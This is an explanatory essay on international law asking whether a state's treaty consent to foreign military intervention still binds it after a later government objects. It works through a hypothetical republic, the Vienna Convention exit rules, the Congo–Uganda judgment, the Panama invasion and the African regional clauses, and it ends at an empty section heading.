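# Whether Advance Consent to Intervention, Given by Treaty, Binds a State That Later Objects

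## How a state can permit foreign action in advance, and what it means to object later

Advance consent to intervention is permission that a state gives by treaty, before any crisis, for other states or an international organisation to act on its territory if a stated event occurs. The treaty provision that gives this permission is called an intervention clause. Large powers put such clauses into treaties with weaker neighbours in the early twentieth century, and several African regional organisations have them now. Lawyers agree that a government can generally invite foreign troops in, but they disagree about whether permission in an old treaty still counts once the territorial state (the state where the troops would act) objects.

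In a hypothetical case, a republic joins a regional treaty in 2000 that allows the member states to jointly send troops into any member where the mass killing of civilians is under way. Eighteen years and three governments later, the republic's army starts killing villagers in a northern province, and the other members vote to send a force. The president says that no foreign soldier may cross the border. When the other members reply that the republic agreed to such action in 2000, the president answers that it no longer agrees.

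### The ban on force and the effect of consent

Without some permission, the operation would be illegal. Under Article 2(4) of the UN Charter, the organisation's 1945 founding treaty, member states may not threaten or use force against "the territorial integrity or political independence of any state". The Charter's two express exceptions are self-defence against an armed attack and action authorised by the UN Security Council. Neither applies if the republic has attacked nobody and the Council has not authorised the operation.

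Two further rules restrict foreign action, both from customary international law, the unwritten law that develops from what states do and accept as binding. The first prohibits states from intervening in one another's internal affairs. *Intervention and the Problematisation of Consent* (Kritsiotis, Corten and Fox, 2023) treats this prohibition as overlapping with the ban on force but wider, since intervention can be political or economic while "force" in the Charter means armed force. The second requires states to respect each other's territory, which generally rules out entering another state's land, airspace or waters without its consent, as *Consent to the Use of Force and International Law Supremacy* (Deeks, 2013) explains. An army that crosses a border uninvited can break both of these rules and the ban on force at once.

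A government's consent answers all three complaints. The usual authority for this is a brief remark in a 1986 judgment of the International Court of Justice, the UN's main court. Nicaragua had sued the United States for supporting the contras, rebels fighting the Nicaraguan government. In paragraph 246, which Peters quotes at length in *Principle and Practice of Armed Intervention and Consent*, the judges reasoned that the ban on intervention would mean very little if rebels could invite foreign help, since intervention is "already allowable at the request of the government of a State". The remark was an aside, because Nicaragua's government had not invited the United States. Nolte (2011) nonetheless calls it authoritative in *Intervention by Invitation*, and the International Law Association's *Use of Force* (2022) says it is uncontested that consent can provide a legal basis for military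 operations abroad. Deeks found more disagreement, but mostly about newer uses of consent, such as strikes on terrorist groups. Some scholars think consent in these cases answers only the complaint about sovereignty, and that the acting state needs another justification for the force.

The judges in 1986 were thinking of a government that asks for help, so their statement does not settle what happens when a government in 2018 refuses an intervention that its predecessor agreed to in 2000.

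The question is difficult partly because lawyers have never agreed on how consent affects the legality of force. On one account, Article 2(4) does not cover an invited army, because the absence of consent is part of what makes force unlawful. The British government took this view in 2014 of its action against the armed group Islamic State. On another account, Article 2(4) does prohibit the operation, but consent justifies it, as the International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, set out in its articles on state responsibility. Peters mentions a third possibility, that consent merely excuses the acting state from the consequences.

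The choice between these accounts matters for treaties because many lawyers regard the ban on force as a peremptory norm (jus cogens), a rule that states cannot set aside by agreement and that voids any treaty conflicting with it. If consent is only a justification, an intervention clause starts to look like an agreement to set aside the ban. But the same reasoning would also condemn an ordinary invitation from a government under attack, which hardly anyone thinks unlawful. The first account, under which force is unlawful only where consent is missing, avoids that result. It does not settle the republic's case, though, because it leaves open whether the consent that matters is the one given at signature or consent at the time the troops arrive.

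### Permission for one operation, and permission for a kind of event

Most invitations are ad hoc consent, meaning permission for one particular operation that is about to happen. Mali's interim president asked France for help in 2013, and Iraq wrote to the United Nations in June 2014 asking for training, technology and weapons to fight Islamic State. A government making such a request knows who its enemy is and roughly what it is asking for.

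A government that signs an intervention clause agrees to intervention in described circumstances that may arise decades later, without knowing who will then hold power in its own capital or its neighbours'. *An International Law Assessment of ECOWAS’ Threat to Use Force in Niger*, published in the online journal Just Security in August 2023, accepts that this creates a risk of abuse. But it finds no rule that consent must come shortly before the operation or describe it precisely, so it treats advance consent as capable of taking an operation outside Article 2(4). Nolte is more guarded, as he thinks states have not universally accepted that putting an invitation into a treaty changes the legal standards that apply to it.

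Some treaties on military help look like advance consent but still require the government's permission for each operation. During decolonisation, France concluded defence treaties with most of its former African colonies. These allowed French troops to intervene in cases of "internal defence", but only at the request of the African government concerned. France relied on these treaties for a long series of interventions, beginning with Gabon in 1964. If the invented republic had signed a treaty of this kind, its president would have had no need to object, since the members could not have intervened without a request.

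### Four things an objecting government may be doing

An objection here means any statement by the territorial state, made at the time of the foreign action, that it does not want the action. "No foreign soldier may cross the border" is an objection, but it could be any of at least four different legal acts.

The president may simply be declining to confirm the old permission, as the republic has not requested intervention. That refusal leaves the treaty and the consent unchanged, so it stops the operation only if the law requires a fresh request every time. The Institute of International Law, a learned society of international lawyers, took that position in a resolution it adopted at Rhodes in 2011. The resolution offers less support in the republic's case if the fighting there has become a civil war, because, as the International Law Association notes, the Institute limited it to situations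 below the level of an internal armed conflict. Another objection, published in Just Security, is that requiring a fresh request every time would leave the African clauses with no legal effect of their own, which the states that drafted them are unlikely to have intended.

Revocation goes further, because the president withdraws the permission itself, whether or not the republic stays in the treaty. In the 1990s, for example, the Democratic Republic of the Congo allowed Ugandan troops to operate in its eastern border area. On 28 July 1998 the Congolese president, Laurent-Désiré Kabila, announced that he had ended Rwanda's military presence and added that this was the end of all foreign forces in the country. Uganda later argued that he had meant only the Rwandans. The International Court of Justice's *Summary of the Judgment of 19 December 2005* (2005) reports that the judges found the wording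 ambiguous. But Congo accused Uganda of invading it at a summit in Victoria Falls on 7 and 8 August, and the judges held that any consent had ended by the close of that meeting at the latest. Congo had sent no formal notice and did not need to. According to the International Law Association's committee, keeping troops in a country after it withdraws consent can breach Article 2(4), even if nobody fires a shot.

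Lawyers disagree about whether a state can withdraw its consent as freely when it gave that consent in a treaty, and both sides rely on the same paragraph of the Congo judgment. Congo and Uganda had signed a protocol on border security in April 1998, but the judges found that Congo's permission was older than the protocol and did not rest on it. Congo could "thus" withdraw the permission at any time. *Consent-Based Humanitarian Intervention* (Hathaway, Brower et al., 2013) infers that, had the permission come from a treaty, Congo would have had to follow the treaty's formalities. Just Security cites the paragraph as support for a general right to revoke consent that overrides the law of treaties. The word "thus" supports the first reading because it ties Congo's freedom to withdraw to the permission's informal origin, but that reading is still an inference, since the judges did not have to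 decide the point.

Denunciation means leaving the treaty altogether, and treaties often make that slow. A member of the protocol that contains the West African clause must give a year's written notice and keep to its obligations in the meantime. If a treaty has no exit provision, the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, the 1969 code on how treaties begin, operate and end, requires at least twelve months' notice, if states may leave at all. If a president denounces the treaty on the day the force assembles, the state therefore remains bound for about another year, unless the denunciation also counts as a revocation that takes effect at once.

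Finally, the president may be denying that the clause applies. He may argue that it is invalid, for instance because a stronger state coerced the republic into signing or because the clause conflicts with a peremptory norm. The Vienna Convention requires a state making such a claim to notify the other parties and, except in cases of special urgency, wait at least three months for their objections. If the claim is right, however, the members never had a valid permission to rely on. Alternatively, the president may accept the clause completely but argue that the army is fighting insurgents and is not massacring civilians. Consent covers only what lies within its terms, and in the Congo case the judges stressed that the permission given to Uganda had limits of place and purpose. If the stated event has not happened, the troops have no permission, and much then depends on whom the treaty empowers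 to decide whether it has.

These distinctions will probably be harder to draw in a crisis. A frightened government is likely to make several of these statements in one broadcast, and the Congo case suggests that judges may treat a statement as revoking consent even if it does not mention consent. The speaker must also represent the state. Just Security applies the same test to revoking consent as to giving it, which becomes awkward when the person revoking consent has just overthrown the government that gave it.

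### Intervention clauses since 1903

Older intervention clauses explain much of the suspicion of newer ones. Under a treaty of 1903, the United States could intervene in Cuba to protect "life, property and liberty", and President Theodore Roosevelt invoked it to justify sending troops in 1906. Soviet Russia obtained a right to send troops into Persia, now Iran, in a treaty of friendship of 1921. Neither treaty was between equals. Both were signed before the UN Charter, when states faced no general ban on force like today's, so the clauses did not have to be reconciled with one. The Persian clause lasted into the Charter era. After Iran's revolution of 1979, the American lawyer Michael Reisman argued that Moscow could no longer rely on it, because respect for sovereignty had become a peremptory norm since the two states signed the treaty.

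Hathaway and colleagues describe the typical signatory of that period as a small, unstable state that wanted domestic stability or protection for a ruling group. By the middle of the century most states had turned away from such arrangements, chiefly because critics saw them as tools of coercion and colonial control, but some continued to use them. Greece, Turkey and the United Kingdom each reserved a right to act in the 1960 treaty guaranteeing Cyprus's constitutional order, and in 2019 Turkey defended its offensive in northern Syria partly by citing a 1998 agreement on security measures up to five kilometres inside Syrian territory.

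The revival came from Africa, after the mass atrocities of the 1990s. In 1999 the West African bloc ECOWAS adopted a clause that covers, among other events, the overthrow of an elected government. The African Union followed in 2000 with a clause on genocide, war crimes and crimes against humanity, and Central African and Great Lakes states wrote similar provisions. The complaint about unequal bargains is much weaker here, because every member gives the same permission it receives and a collective body decides when to use it. Hathaway and colleagues concede, however, that a strong regional power may still dominate the decision. Members have been reluctant to invoke these clauses, so lawyers have very few cases to argue from.

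### Three answers to the president

Lawyers have given three main answers to the question the republic's president raises. Hathaway and colleagues hold that the treaty binds until the state leaves it by a lawful route, so the president's refusal has no immediate effect. Others hold that a present objection always prevails. The Israeli scholar Yoram Dinstein thinks a state may withdraw such consent at any time, whatever the treaty's terms, and Just Security broadly agrees but leaves open some exceptions. On the third answer, the clause could never have authorised the operation by itself, either because it is void or because a regional organisation needs Security Council approval for enforcement action, the Charter's term for coercive measures. If the president objects, the operation would therefore be lawful only on the first answer. If the president said nothing, it would be lawful on the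 first answer and unlawful on the third. Lawyers who give the second answer would be divided, because some require a fresh request and others think the old permission stands until someone revokes it.

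## The view that the treaty binds until it is lawfully ended

On this view, the republic's permission still stands despite the president's objection, because the republic gave it in a treaty that it has not left. Article 26 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties requires states to perform in good faith the treaties that bind them. Article 27 prevents a state from using its domestic law to excuse a breach, so a new statute barring foreign troops would not help the president. Article 42 allows a state to end or leave a treaty only as the treaty or the Convention provides. A change of government does not release the republic, because treaties bind the state and not just the ministers who signed them.

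The president may reply that a sovereign state cannot sign away control of its own territory. The Permanent Court of International Justice, the forerunner of the International Court of Justice, rejected a similar argument in 1923. The Treaty of Versailles had opened the Kiel Canal, which crosses German territory, to the ships of all nations at peace with Germany. On 21 March 1921 German officials turned away the *Wimbledon*, a steamship carrying munitions for Poland. Germany argued that letting the ship through would have violated its own neutrality orders, issued during the war between Poland and Soviet Russia. The judges held that Germany still had to honour the treaty. They did not regard a treaty promise as a surrender of sovereignty, because "the right of entering into international engagements is an attribute of State sovereignty".

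The judgment only partly supports the other members of the republic's treaty. The *Wimbledon* was a merchant ship, and after Germany refused it passage through the canal, it sailed round through the Danish straits. Britain, France, Italy and Japan then sued Germany and won compensation. Nobody claimed that they could have forced the ship through. So the case establishes that a state breaks the law when it refuses an entry it has promised, but leaves open whether the other parties may enter anyway.

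Defenders of intervention clauses fill this gap by treating the clause as consent already given, rather than only a promise to admit troops later. Hathaway and colleagues argue that a state that signs such a clause agrees at that moment that a future operation under the treaty will not violate its sovereignty. On this view, the permission takes effect with the treaty, and the ban on force never applies to an operation that stays within the treaty's terms. If that is right, the president is trying to cancel permission he has already given, and he needs a lawful way to do it.

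### Why a state might want to bind its successors

The practical argument for this view is that a clause gives no protection against a later government that can cancel it. Suppose the republic signed in 2000 because its leaders feared that a future army might attack part of the population. The government that orders such an attack is the one most likely to object to foreign troops. If its objection ends the permission, the clause works only when the government wants help, which it could request without the clause.

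Hathaway and colleagues compare the signatory to someone who has tied himself to the mast. They regard the clause as an exercise of sovereignty because the state uses its power to consent in order to protect its population if its own institutions fail. They also cite the political scientist Andrew Moravcsik, who found that developing democracies sometimes seek international human rights institutions as a guard against backsliding. That parallel supports the motive for consenting in advance better than it supports intervention as the method, because a government can defy a human rights court's judgment, whereas an intervention force takes control of roads and towns.

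The argument is also harder to defend when a government has a respectable reason to change its mind. The republic's voters might have elected a president who promised to leave the treaty, perhaps because a neighbour had become a dictatorship since 2000. The clause binds that president as much as one who is ordering massacres. Defenders must either accept this result or explain who would decide which kind of president is objecting.

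A comparison with the UN Charter gives the view some legal support. Every member of the United Nations has agreed that the Security Council may authorise force on its territory, and most lawyers think that a member cannot stop such an operation by withdrawing its consent just before it begins. Hathaway and colleagues conclude that sovereignty does not require every permission to be revocable on demand. They admit that a regional treaty is not equal to the Charter, which matters because the Charter itself contains both the ban on force and the Council's power to authorise it. The comparison therefore shows that a state can give lasting permission, but not that a group of states can create a further permission of the same kind by treaty.

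### How far the defenders go

Peter Harrell, an American lawyer, made one of the bolder statements of the view in a 2008 law journal note. He argued that force used with a legitimate government's consent violates neither the territory nor the political independence of the state, and that consent given by treaty is sufficient. Hafner (2009), in *Present Problems of the Use of Force in International Law*, a report for the Institute of International Law, quotes Harrell's conclusion that an earlier treaty "can trump the present wishes of the State government". Harrell accepted, however, that peremptory norms limit what such a treaty can permit. He made the argument chiefly for regional organisations such as ECOWAS and the African Union. A single powerful state can decide alone that its treaty right has arisen, but inside an organisation smaller states can bargain together, and the rules may require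 more than a simple majority.

Hathaway and colleagues build on Harrell's work, using the term "proactive consent". They too prefer regional organisations, though they regard this as good policy and think two states could validly make such a treaty between themselves.

They accept one complication about who may speak for the state. After the 2009 coup in Honduras, the new rulers tried to take the country out of the Organization of American States before the organisation could suspend it. The organisation refused to recognise the withdrawal, on the ground that only a legitimate government could make one. By the same reasoning, an unrecognised regime in the republic could not denounce the intervention treaty, even with a full year's notice. But Hathaway and colleagues do not think that a recognised government loses its power to withdraw merely because it has taken part in atrocities, though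 it must still wait out the notice period.

Mahnoush Arsanjani and Michael Reisman defend a much narrower position in their June 2009 answer to a questionnaire that Hafner had sent to members of the Institute. They wrote that a state may withdraw its consent at any time if the treaty contains no specific terms on the point. This implies that suitable terms could make consent harder to withdraw, although they did not say so directly or describe such terms. If a clause is worded generally, they would also presume that the intervening states need a fresh request. They thought that whether a particular treaty amounts to consent at all depends on how one interprets it, and they gave that answer only on the assumption that such treaties do not in themselves conflict with a peremptory norm. Under their position, unlike Harrell's, the president can therefore argue that the clause is too vague to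 operate without a request, or that the treaty never restricted his right to withdraw consent.

Whether the second argument works depends on what counts as a specific term. The republic's treaty requires a year's notice from any state that wants to leave. Hathaway and colleagues would apply that period to the permission too, since they see no way of withdrawing it while the treaty lasts. A lawyer following Arsanjani and Reisman could reply that the notice period concerns membership and was never meant to settle whether troops may enter over an objection. The drafters could have prevented the dispute by adding a sentence saying that consent under the clause continues until denunciation takes effect, even if the government declares otherwise.

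Lawyers have long read treaties narrowly in this way. In the Kiel Canal case, the German judge Walther Schücking (1923) wrote separately that a standing right over foreign territory is exceptional, and that lawyers should interpret it to limit sovereignty as little as possible. The majority would read a doubtful text narrowly, but would not override plain words. Hafner similarly argues that a military clause can remove the need for a fresh request only if it clearly specifies the conditions and character of the action. Some treaties expressly require a request. The European Union's "solidarity clause", for example, obliges members to help a state after a terrorist attack or a disaster, but only when that state's political authorities ask.

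### The lawful exits, and how long they take

On this view, the president's remaining hope is to leave the treaty in time. Suppose the republic's army begins killing villagers on 3 June 2018. On 4 June the other members vote to intervene, and the president decides to withdraw from the treaty. Their troops will reach the border on 5 June.

The president would look first at the treaty's own exit provision, which parties must follow under Article 54 of the Vienna Convention. If it requires a year's written notice, a letter sent on 4 June 2018 takes effect on 4 June 2019. A television address does not count as notice, and if someone below the rank of foreign minister signs the letter, the other parties may ask for proof of authority. The president normally cannot drop the intervention clause alone, because under Article 44 a state that denounces a treaty must denounce all of it, unless the treaty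 provides otherwise or the parties agree. The African Union's clause is in its founding treaty, so a member that wanted to escape it by denunciation would have to leave the union, and would be bound by its obligations as a member until it left.

Article 54 also allows a state to leave at any time if all the other parties consent. This is the only way the republic could leave by 5 June, but it is of little use because any other party can block it, including the states that have just voted to send troops.

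If the treaty has no exit provision, Article 56 presumes that no party may withdraw. The president would have to prove that the parties meant to allow withdrawal, or that the nature of the treaty implies a right to withdraw. Even if he succeeds, the Convention requires twelve months' notice, so the withdrawal would again take effect only in June 2019.

He might then argue that circumstances have changed since 2000. Article 62 makes this hard. The change must be fundamental, and the parties must not have foreseen it. The circumstances at signature must have been an essential basis of their consent, and the change must radically transform the obligations the state still has to perform. A massacre cannot meet these conditions, since the parties foresaw massacres when they wrote the clause. The president also cannot rely on a change that results from his own state's breach of the treaty. His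 best argument might be that one member has come to dominate the organisation since 2000, so a permission given to a group of equals now belongs in practice to a single neighbour. Judges would probably be sceptical. In 1997 the International Court of Justice rejected Hungary's claim that the political and economic changes around the end of communism had released it from a 1977 treaty with Czechoslovakia on dams along the Danube.

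Even a good argument under Article 62 would not release the republic at once. Article 65 sets the same notice procedure for it as for a claim that a treaty is invalid, so the president would have to wait until 4 September 2018 unless the case was specially urgent. Hathaway and colleagues consider whether an approaching army makes the case urgent, and answer that urgency could shorten the wait but not remove the duty to notify the other parties and give them some chance to object. If any party objects, the two sides must look for a peaceful settlement, and if they have not found one after twelve months, either may start conciliation.

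None of these routes is likely to have released the republic by 5 June, so the troops may lawfully cross the border that day. Hathaway and colleagues recommend that every such treaty require a one-year delay before withdrawal takes effect, so that a government cannot leave when it sees an intervention coming. But if the president does not withdraw his notice, the treaty ceases to bind the republic on 4 June 2019, and a force still in the country would then need another legal ground to stay.

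A notice period works best against a government that the crisis has taken by surprise. A patient government can give notice, wait a year and then begin the killing. The military governments of Burkina Faso, Mali and Niger announced in January 2024 that they were leaving ECOWAS, and *ECOWAS in Crisis*, by the German policy institute GPPi, dates their departure to 29 January 2025. GPPi also reports that the three had formed a defence pact in response to ECOWAS's threat of force against Niger.

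The delay also applies to a government that has done nothing wrong. If the member states have mistaken a battle with insurgents for a massacre, the president cannot quickly end the permission. Where the treaty lets the members decide whether the clause applies, he has to persuade the same states that just voted against him.

A more general doubt is whether these rules suit armed intervention at all. Klabbers (2025), in *Disagreement Reduced to Writing*, argues that the Vienna Convention's drafters knew private law better than public law and modelled treaties on contracts, so the Convention suits simple bargains, such as a sale by one state to another, but fits more complicated undertakings badly. An intervention clause is very different from a sale because it concerns who may use force inside a country. The exit rules still apply to such a clause, since the Convention covers written treaties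 between states whatever their subject. But Klabbers's argument weakens the suggestion that the drafters had considered a case like the republic's and decided against the president.

### The Panama Canal treaties and the invasion of 1989

The United States obtained an unusually narrow standing right to intervene in 1977, when it agreed by treaty to transfer the Panama Canal to Panama. Hafner describes it as a right to use military force against an armed attack or other action that threatens the security of the canal or of ships passing through it. The purpose was to keep the canal neutral, secure and open to ships of all nations. Hafner thinks the United States could exercise this right without a new request from Panama, partly because the operation would protect the canal rather than help the Panamanian government.

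When the United States ratified the treaties in 1978, it attached statements that narrowed the right further. It declared that its actions would never be directed against Panama's territorial integrity or political independence, and that the treaties should not be interpreted as giving it a right to intervene in Panama's internal affairs. Panama had therefore agreed in advance to the defence of the canal, but not to the United States deciding who governed the country.

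In December 1989 American troops invaded Panama and overthrew its military ruler, Manuel Noriega. The United States gave several justifications, including the defence of American citizens and the protection of its rights under the canal treaties. The treaty argument was weak even if treaty consent survives an objection. Hafner, drawing on a study by the lawyer Max Hilaire, reasons that the United States could not invoke the treaties because nothing threatened the canal's neutrality or the passage of ships. The American lawyer Louis Henkin went further and argued that a treaty allowing such an invasion would have been void. The UN General Assembly deplored the invasion by 75 votes to 20, with 40 abstentions.

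A government that accepted the canal treaties in full could still condemn the invasion, because it went well beyond what Panama had permitted. The vote therefore does not show that states rejected advance consent. Their reaction would have been a much better test if American troops had instead entered to clear a blockade of the canal, over Noriega's protest and without touching his government. The episode does illustrate the danger of letting the holder of a standing right judge for itself when the right applies. The treaties' narrow wording gave other states a clear reason to call the invasion unlawful, but it did not prevent the invasion.

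Carnegie Endowment (2025) reports that President Donald Trump refused to rule out taking the Panama Canal by force. The 1977 treaties would not support such an operation, because the right to keep the canal open and neutral does not include a right to own it.

### Whether such clauses only serve the strong

Panama fits the old complaint that intervention clauses give powerful states a legal pretext for controlling weak ones. The classic treaty of guarantee let a stronger state intervene on its own to preserve a particular dynasty or form of government (Mageste Castelar Campos 2020). The view that such treaties bind until they are lawfully ended would seem to protect the guarantor's privileges.

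Defenders can point out that the law already voids the worst of these bargains. Under Article 52 of the Vienna Convention, a treaty is void if one side obtained it by an unlawful threat or use of force. But the article does not mention debt, trade or aid, which are more common ways to pressure a small state. Wippman, in *Military Intervention, Regional Organizations, and Host-State Consent*, notes that it is sometimes doubtful whether a state consented to intervention voluntarily. States also seldom use the rules on invalidity. Klabbers cites Anthony Aust, a former British Foreign Office lawyer, who in more than thirty-five years of practice knew of only one occasion on which a state suggested that an existing treaty might be invalid.

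A better reply is that ad hoc consent is open to the same abuse. A strong state that cannot rely on an old treaty may press a weak government for an invitation, or invent one. The Soviet Union claimed an invitation when it entered Afghanistan in 1979, and Hafner reports that other states did not believe the claim. Letting governments cancel treaty consent at will would not have helped the Afghans. When a treaty clause is published, other states can at least compare the operation with the clause's terms, as they could in Panama's case.

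Regional clauses also differ from the old guarantees because every member gives the same permission, though this equality can be rather formal. Vladimir-Djuro Degan, a member of the Institute, remarked in his comments to Hafner that nobody expects the United States to ask Panama for military help. Within a region, too, a small state is unlikely to lead an intervention in its largest neighbour. Strong members can also keep an organisation quiet about their own conduct. Hathaway and colleagues cite Ethiopia's 2006 intervention in Somalia, to which the African Union's Peace and Security Council failed to respond.

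Reactions from outside the region offer some support for treating these clauses differently. In a 2024 article in the *Harvard International Law Journal*, Birath found that other states were largely silent about ECOWAS interventions in Liberia, Sierra Leone and The Gambia. NATO's intervention in Kosovo, in a country that did not belong to the alliance, drew a clear reaction. Membership may explain part of this difference, but silence is weak evidence of legal opinion because governments also keep quiet about conflicts in which they have little at stake.

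Much of the protection against a dominant member therefore has to come from the voting rules, which vary widely. The ECOWAS protocol lets a council of nine states decide. Six of them make a quorum and two thirds of those present can authorise force, so four governments are enough to send troops into another member state. Hathaway and colleagues consider this too few and call the protocol's list of triggering events "dangerously broad". They prefer the African Union's rule, which requires the votes of two thirds of the members present at an assembly of all the heads of state. They also want the organisation to report every intervention to the Security Council and explain its reasons, much as the Charter requires of states that use force in self-defence.

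## The view that a present objection always prevails

On the opposing view, the president's refusal is enough to keep the troops out. The year's notice makes no difference, because foreign force is lawful only while the territorial state permits it. A treaty signed in 2000 is evidence of what the republic permitted then, but by the time the force reaches the border on 5 June 2018, everyone knows that the republic refuses.

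Lawyers who take this view disagree about what the treaty achieves before the state objects. Some hold that the treaty is never enough by itself, so the other members need a new request for every operation. The Institute of International Law adopted this fresh-request rule in September 2011 in *Military Assistance on Request*, known as the Rhodes Resolution. Others prefer a revocation rule, under which the treaty gives sufficient permission until the state withdraws that permission, which it may do at any time. The article in Just Security defends this rule. Both rules prohibit the operation against the republic, but they lead to different results when the state has said nothing or has no government left to speak for it.

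### When nobody objects

Suppose the army starts killing villagers on 3 June and the president says nothing. Under the revocation rule, the other members may send their troops in on 5 June, because the permission given in 2000 still stands. Under the fresh-request rule, they must wait at the border until the president asks for them, which a president responsible for the killing will not do.

One argument for the fresh-request rule is that silence is hard to interpret. Hafner thinks consent to military action must be explicit and leave no doubt, because such action is so intrusive. A government may be silent because it agrees, because it is still negotiating or because it has no way to communicate, and a clause signed by an earlier government does not show which. Just Security accepts that the state's wishes at the time must always count, but treats the right to revoke consent as sufficient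 protection for them. A president who can still broadcast can exercise that right with a short statement.

The argument for the revocation rule is stronger when the state has no functioning government. If the republic's president and cabinet died in an explosion and rival militias divided the capital, nobody could request intervention. Under the fresh-request rule, the members could not use the clause when civilians may need it most, and would have to go to the Security Council. Under the revocation rule, they could still act, because nobody would have the authority to withdraw the permission.

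Where no treaty exists, some lawyers would presume that a collapsed state consents to a rescue. Wippman objects that a single neighbour could rely on the same presumption without the checks of a collective decision, unless the presumption rests on a regional organisation's charter or another treaty. An intervention clause arguably needs no presumption. Under the International Law Commission's commentary on state responsibility, which Hafner quotes, a state must have actually expressed its consent, and others may not infer it from what the state would have said if asked. The republic did express its consent, though eighteen years earlier.

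A rule requiring a request may also encourage interveners to find someone to make one. When the United States invaded Grenada in 1983, it first relied on a call for help from the Organization of Eastern Caribbean States and on a power vacuum in the country. A day later, according to Nolte, Dominica claimed that Grenada's Governor-General had issued an invitation, and the United States cited it the day after. The Governor-General's authority was largely ceremonial, as Wippman notes, and the invitation did not persuade most states.

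The American lawyer Tom Farer imagined a treaty in which a group of Caribbean democracies and some NATO members would agree that if someone seized power unconstitutionally in one of the Caribbean states, the others could restore the elected government by force. They would act at the request of the ousted officials, or by a two-thirds vote if those officials could not be reached. Farer thought such an operation lawful because the state had already consented. If intervention requires a fresh request, the two-thirds vote would be useless, even though it was meant for cases where the officials might be in prison. If advance consent stands until it is revoked, the vote would suffice unless someone entitled to speak for the state objected, and lawyers dispute whether coup leaders can do that.

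### The Rhodes Resolution

Article 4(3) of the Institute's resolution provides that if military assistance rests on a treaty, "an ad hoc request is required for the specific case". Article 5 lets the state end its request or withdraw its consent "at any time, irrespective of the expression of consent through a treaty". Article 4(3) therefore governs whether foreign troops may enter, while Article 5 allows a government that invited them to send them home early, even if a treaty fixed the length of their stay. A lawyer can accept Article 5 and reject Article 4(3), which is roughly the position in Just Security.

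The resolution is stricter about new requests than the report that preceded it. Hafner, the Institute's rapporteur on the subject, had accepted in 2009 that a sufficiently specific clause could make a new request unnecessary, although the state could still revoke its consent. The resolution contains no exception for specific clauses.

Even so, the resolution has little direct bearing on the republic. It leaves out civil wars and describes the purpose of military assistance as helping the requesting state against "non-State actors or individual persons within its territory", whereas the force that the other members want to send would be fighting the republic's own army. Supporters of the fresh-request rule might answer that if a government must agree afresh to friendly troops, it must also agree afresh to hostile ones, but that does not necessarily follow. Requiring a request makes sense when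 troops come to help the government, since they will be working for it and need to know what it wants, but much less sense when states wrote the clause to restrain a government.

The resolution does not bind states either. The Institute's members are lawyers acting in their own names, and it can be unclear whether they are describing existing law or proposing new law. In 1975 the Institute voted 16 to 6, with 16 abstentions, to adopt a resolution against outside help in civil wars. Schindler, whose report led to the resolution, regarded the text as a proposal. The American lawyer Oscar Schachter gave such texts more weight. He found them persuasive and thought they should influence what states do, though he did not think they were clearly existing law in every detail.

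The Rhodes Resolution probably deserves similar treatment, so its authority depends largely on how states behave. Some scholars point out that states have been reluctant to rely on advance consent alone. We would expect this reluctance if Article 4(3) were the law, but it is weak evidence because a government that sends troops abroad usually offers every justification it has.

The International Law Association may provide a more recent authority. Its committee on the use of force was mandated to study military assistance in 2018. In 2022 it issued an interim report and promised a final one for 2026, with sections on treaty consent, ad hoc consent and withdrawal. One member, Erika de Wet, presented a paper on the timing of consent and in 2020 published a version on whether military assistance with earlier consent violates Article 2(4). In the interim report, the committee does not choose between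 the fresh-request rule and the revocation rule. When explaining its terminology, it writes that what matters is that the state validly consented before the operation. A treaty clause could meet that description as well as a last-minute invitation, but the committee was discussing who takes the first step, not how old consent may be.

The association's page for its August 2026 Vienna conference, *82nd Biennial International Law Conference Vienna 2026*, lists the committee in a table of reports and resolutions but gives no findings. The association plans to publish the full conference report in 2027.

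### What Congo withdrew in 1998

Lawyers who believe that a state may withdraw treaty consent at any time often cite the dispute between Congo and Uganda. According to the International Court of Justice (ICJ) judgment, *Case Concerning Armed Activities on the Territory of the Congo* (2005), President Kabila's government let Ugandan troops fight anti-Ugandan rebels in the border area from mid-1997. Congo's pleadings refer to authorised operations in December 1997, in February 1998 and in July 1998, when Congo allowed Ugandan units to move to Ntabi, inside its territory, to fight the rebels more effectively. The permission was informal and recent, and the same government gave it and later ended it, so it was much closer to a series of ad hoc permissions than to an intervention clause.

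The treaty, a protocol of 27 April 1998, came later and added little. In it, the two governments agreed that their armies would work together to keep the shared border secure and peaceful. Congo argued that this promise did not invite either army into the other's country. The judges' treatment of the protocol is slightly puzzling, because in paragraph 46 they thought that Congo would permit the troops to remain "by virtue of the Protocol", but in paragraph 47 they held that the protocol was not the legal basis of the permission. They probably meant that the protocol continued an existing arrangement.

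Uganda had argued that Congo could end the permission only by formally denouncing the protocol. If the judges had thought that a state may always withdraw its consent to foreign troops, they could have rejected this argument in a sentence. Instead, they relied on the permission being older than the protocol, perhaps only to avoid deciding more than they had to. The judgment does not cover a treaty promise not to withdraw consent, because Congo had made no such promise.

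Some accounts make the ruling sound broader. The American Society of International Law (ASIL) says the judges found that the protocol "did not require more formal renunciation", which suggests that Congo had informally ended a treaty about troops. Nolte cites the judgment for a general rule that neither an invitation nor its withdrawal needs a particular form. His rule is easier to defend because it concerns only how a state withdraws its consent. A state might be able to withdraw consent without a formal letter and still have promised not to withdraw it before a certain date.

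A less familiar part of the judgment counts against the fresh-request rule. Uganda argued that Congo had consented again in the Lusaka ceasefire agreement of July 1999, which scheduled the withdrawal of foreign forces for 180 days after signature and required them to stay in their recorded positions until then. The ICJ disagreed, holding that Congo had accepted an orderly way of ending the Ugandan presence but had not accepted that the presence was lawful. The judges made one exception, finding consent in the Luanda Agreement of 2002, which authorised Ugandan troops to remain on Mount Ruwenzori if necessary until new security arrangements were in place.

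A treaty can itself give consent, at least if its words are clear enough. But the Luanda Agreement concerned one mountain and an army that the Congolese government already knew well, so it is very different from a clause consenting to intervention over massacres that may happen decades later. The judges also had no reason to decide whether Congo could have cancelled its consent early.

Supporters of the revocation rule can also cite Article 3(e) of the Definition of Aggression, which the UN General Assembly adopted in 1974. It treats it as aggression if foreign troops who are in a country by agreement breach the agreement's conditions or stay "beyond the termination of the agreement". Hafner suggests that the right to revoke could rest on these words. He reasons that if the drafters assumed a state may end such a treaty unilaterally, the state must also be free to end a unilateral permission.

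The argument depends on that assumption, and the article does not specify how an agreement terminates. A defender of the treaty-based view could reply that an agreement that requires a year's notice terminates at the end of that year, so troops who leave by then have not overstayed. The article also does not directly help the republic's president, because it concerns troops already in the country.

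### Egypt's promise to the United Nations

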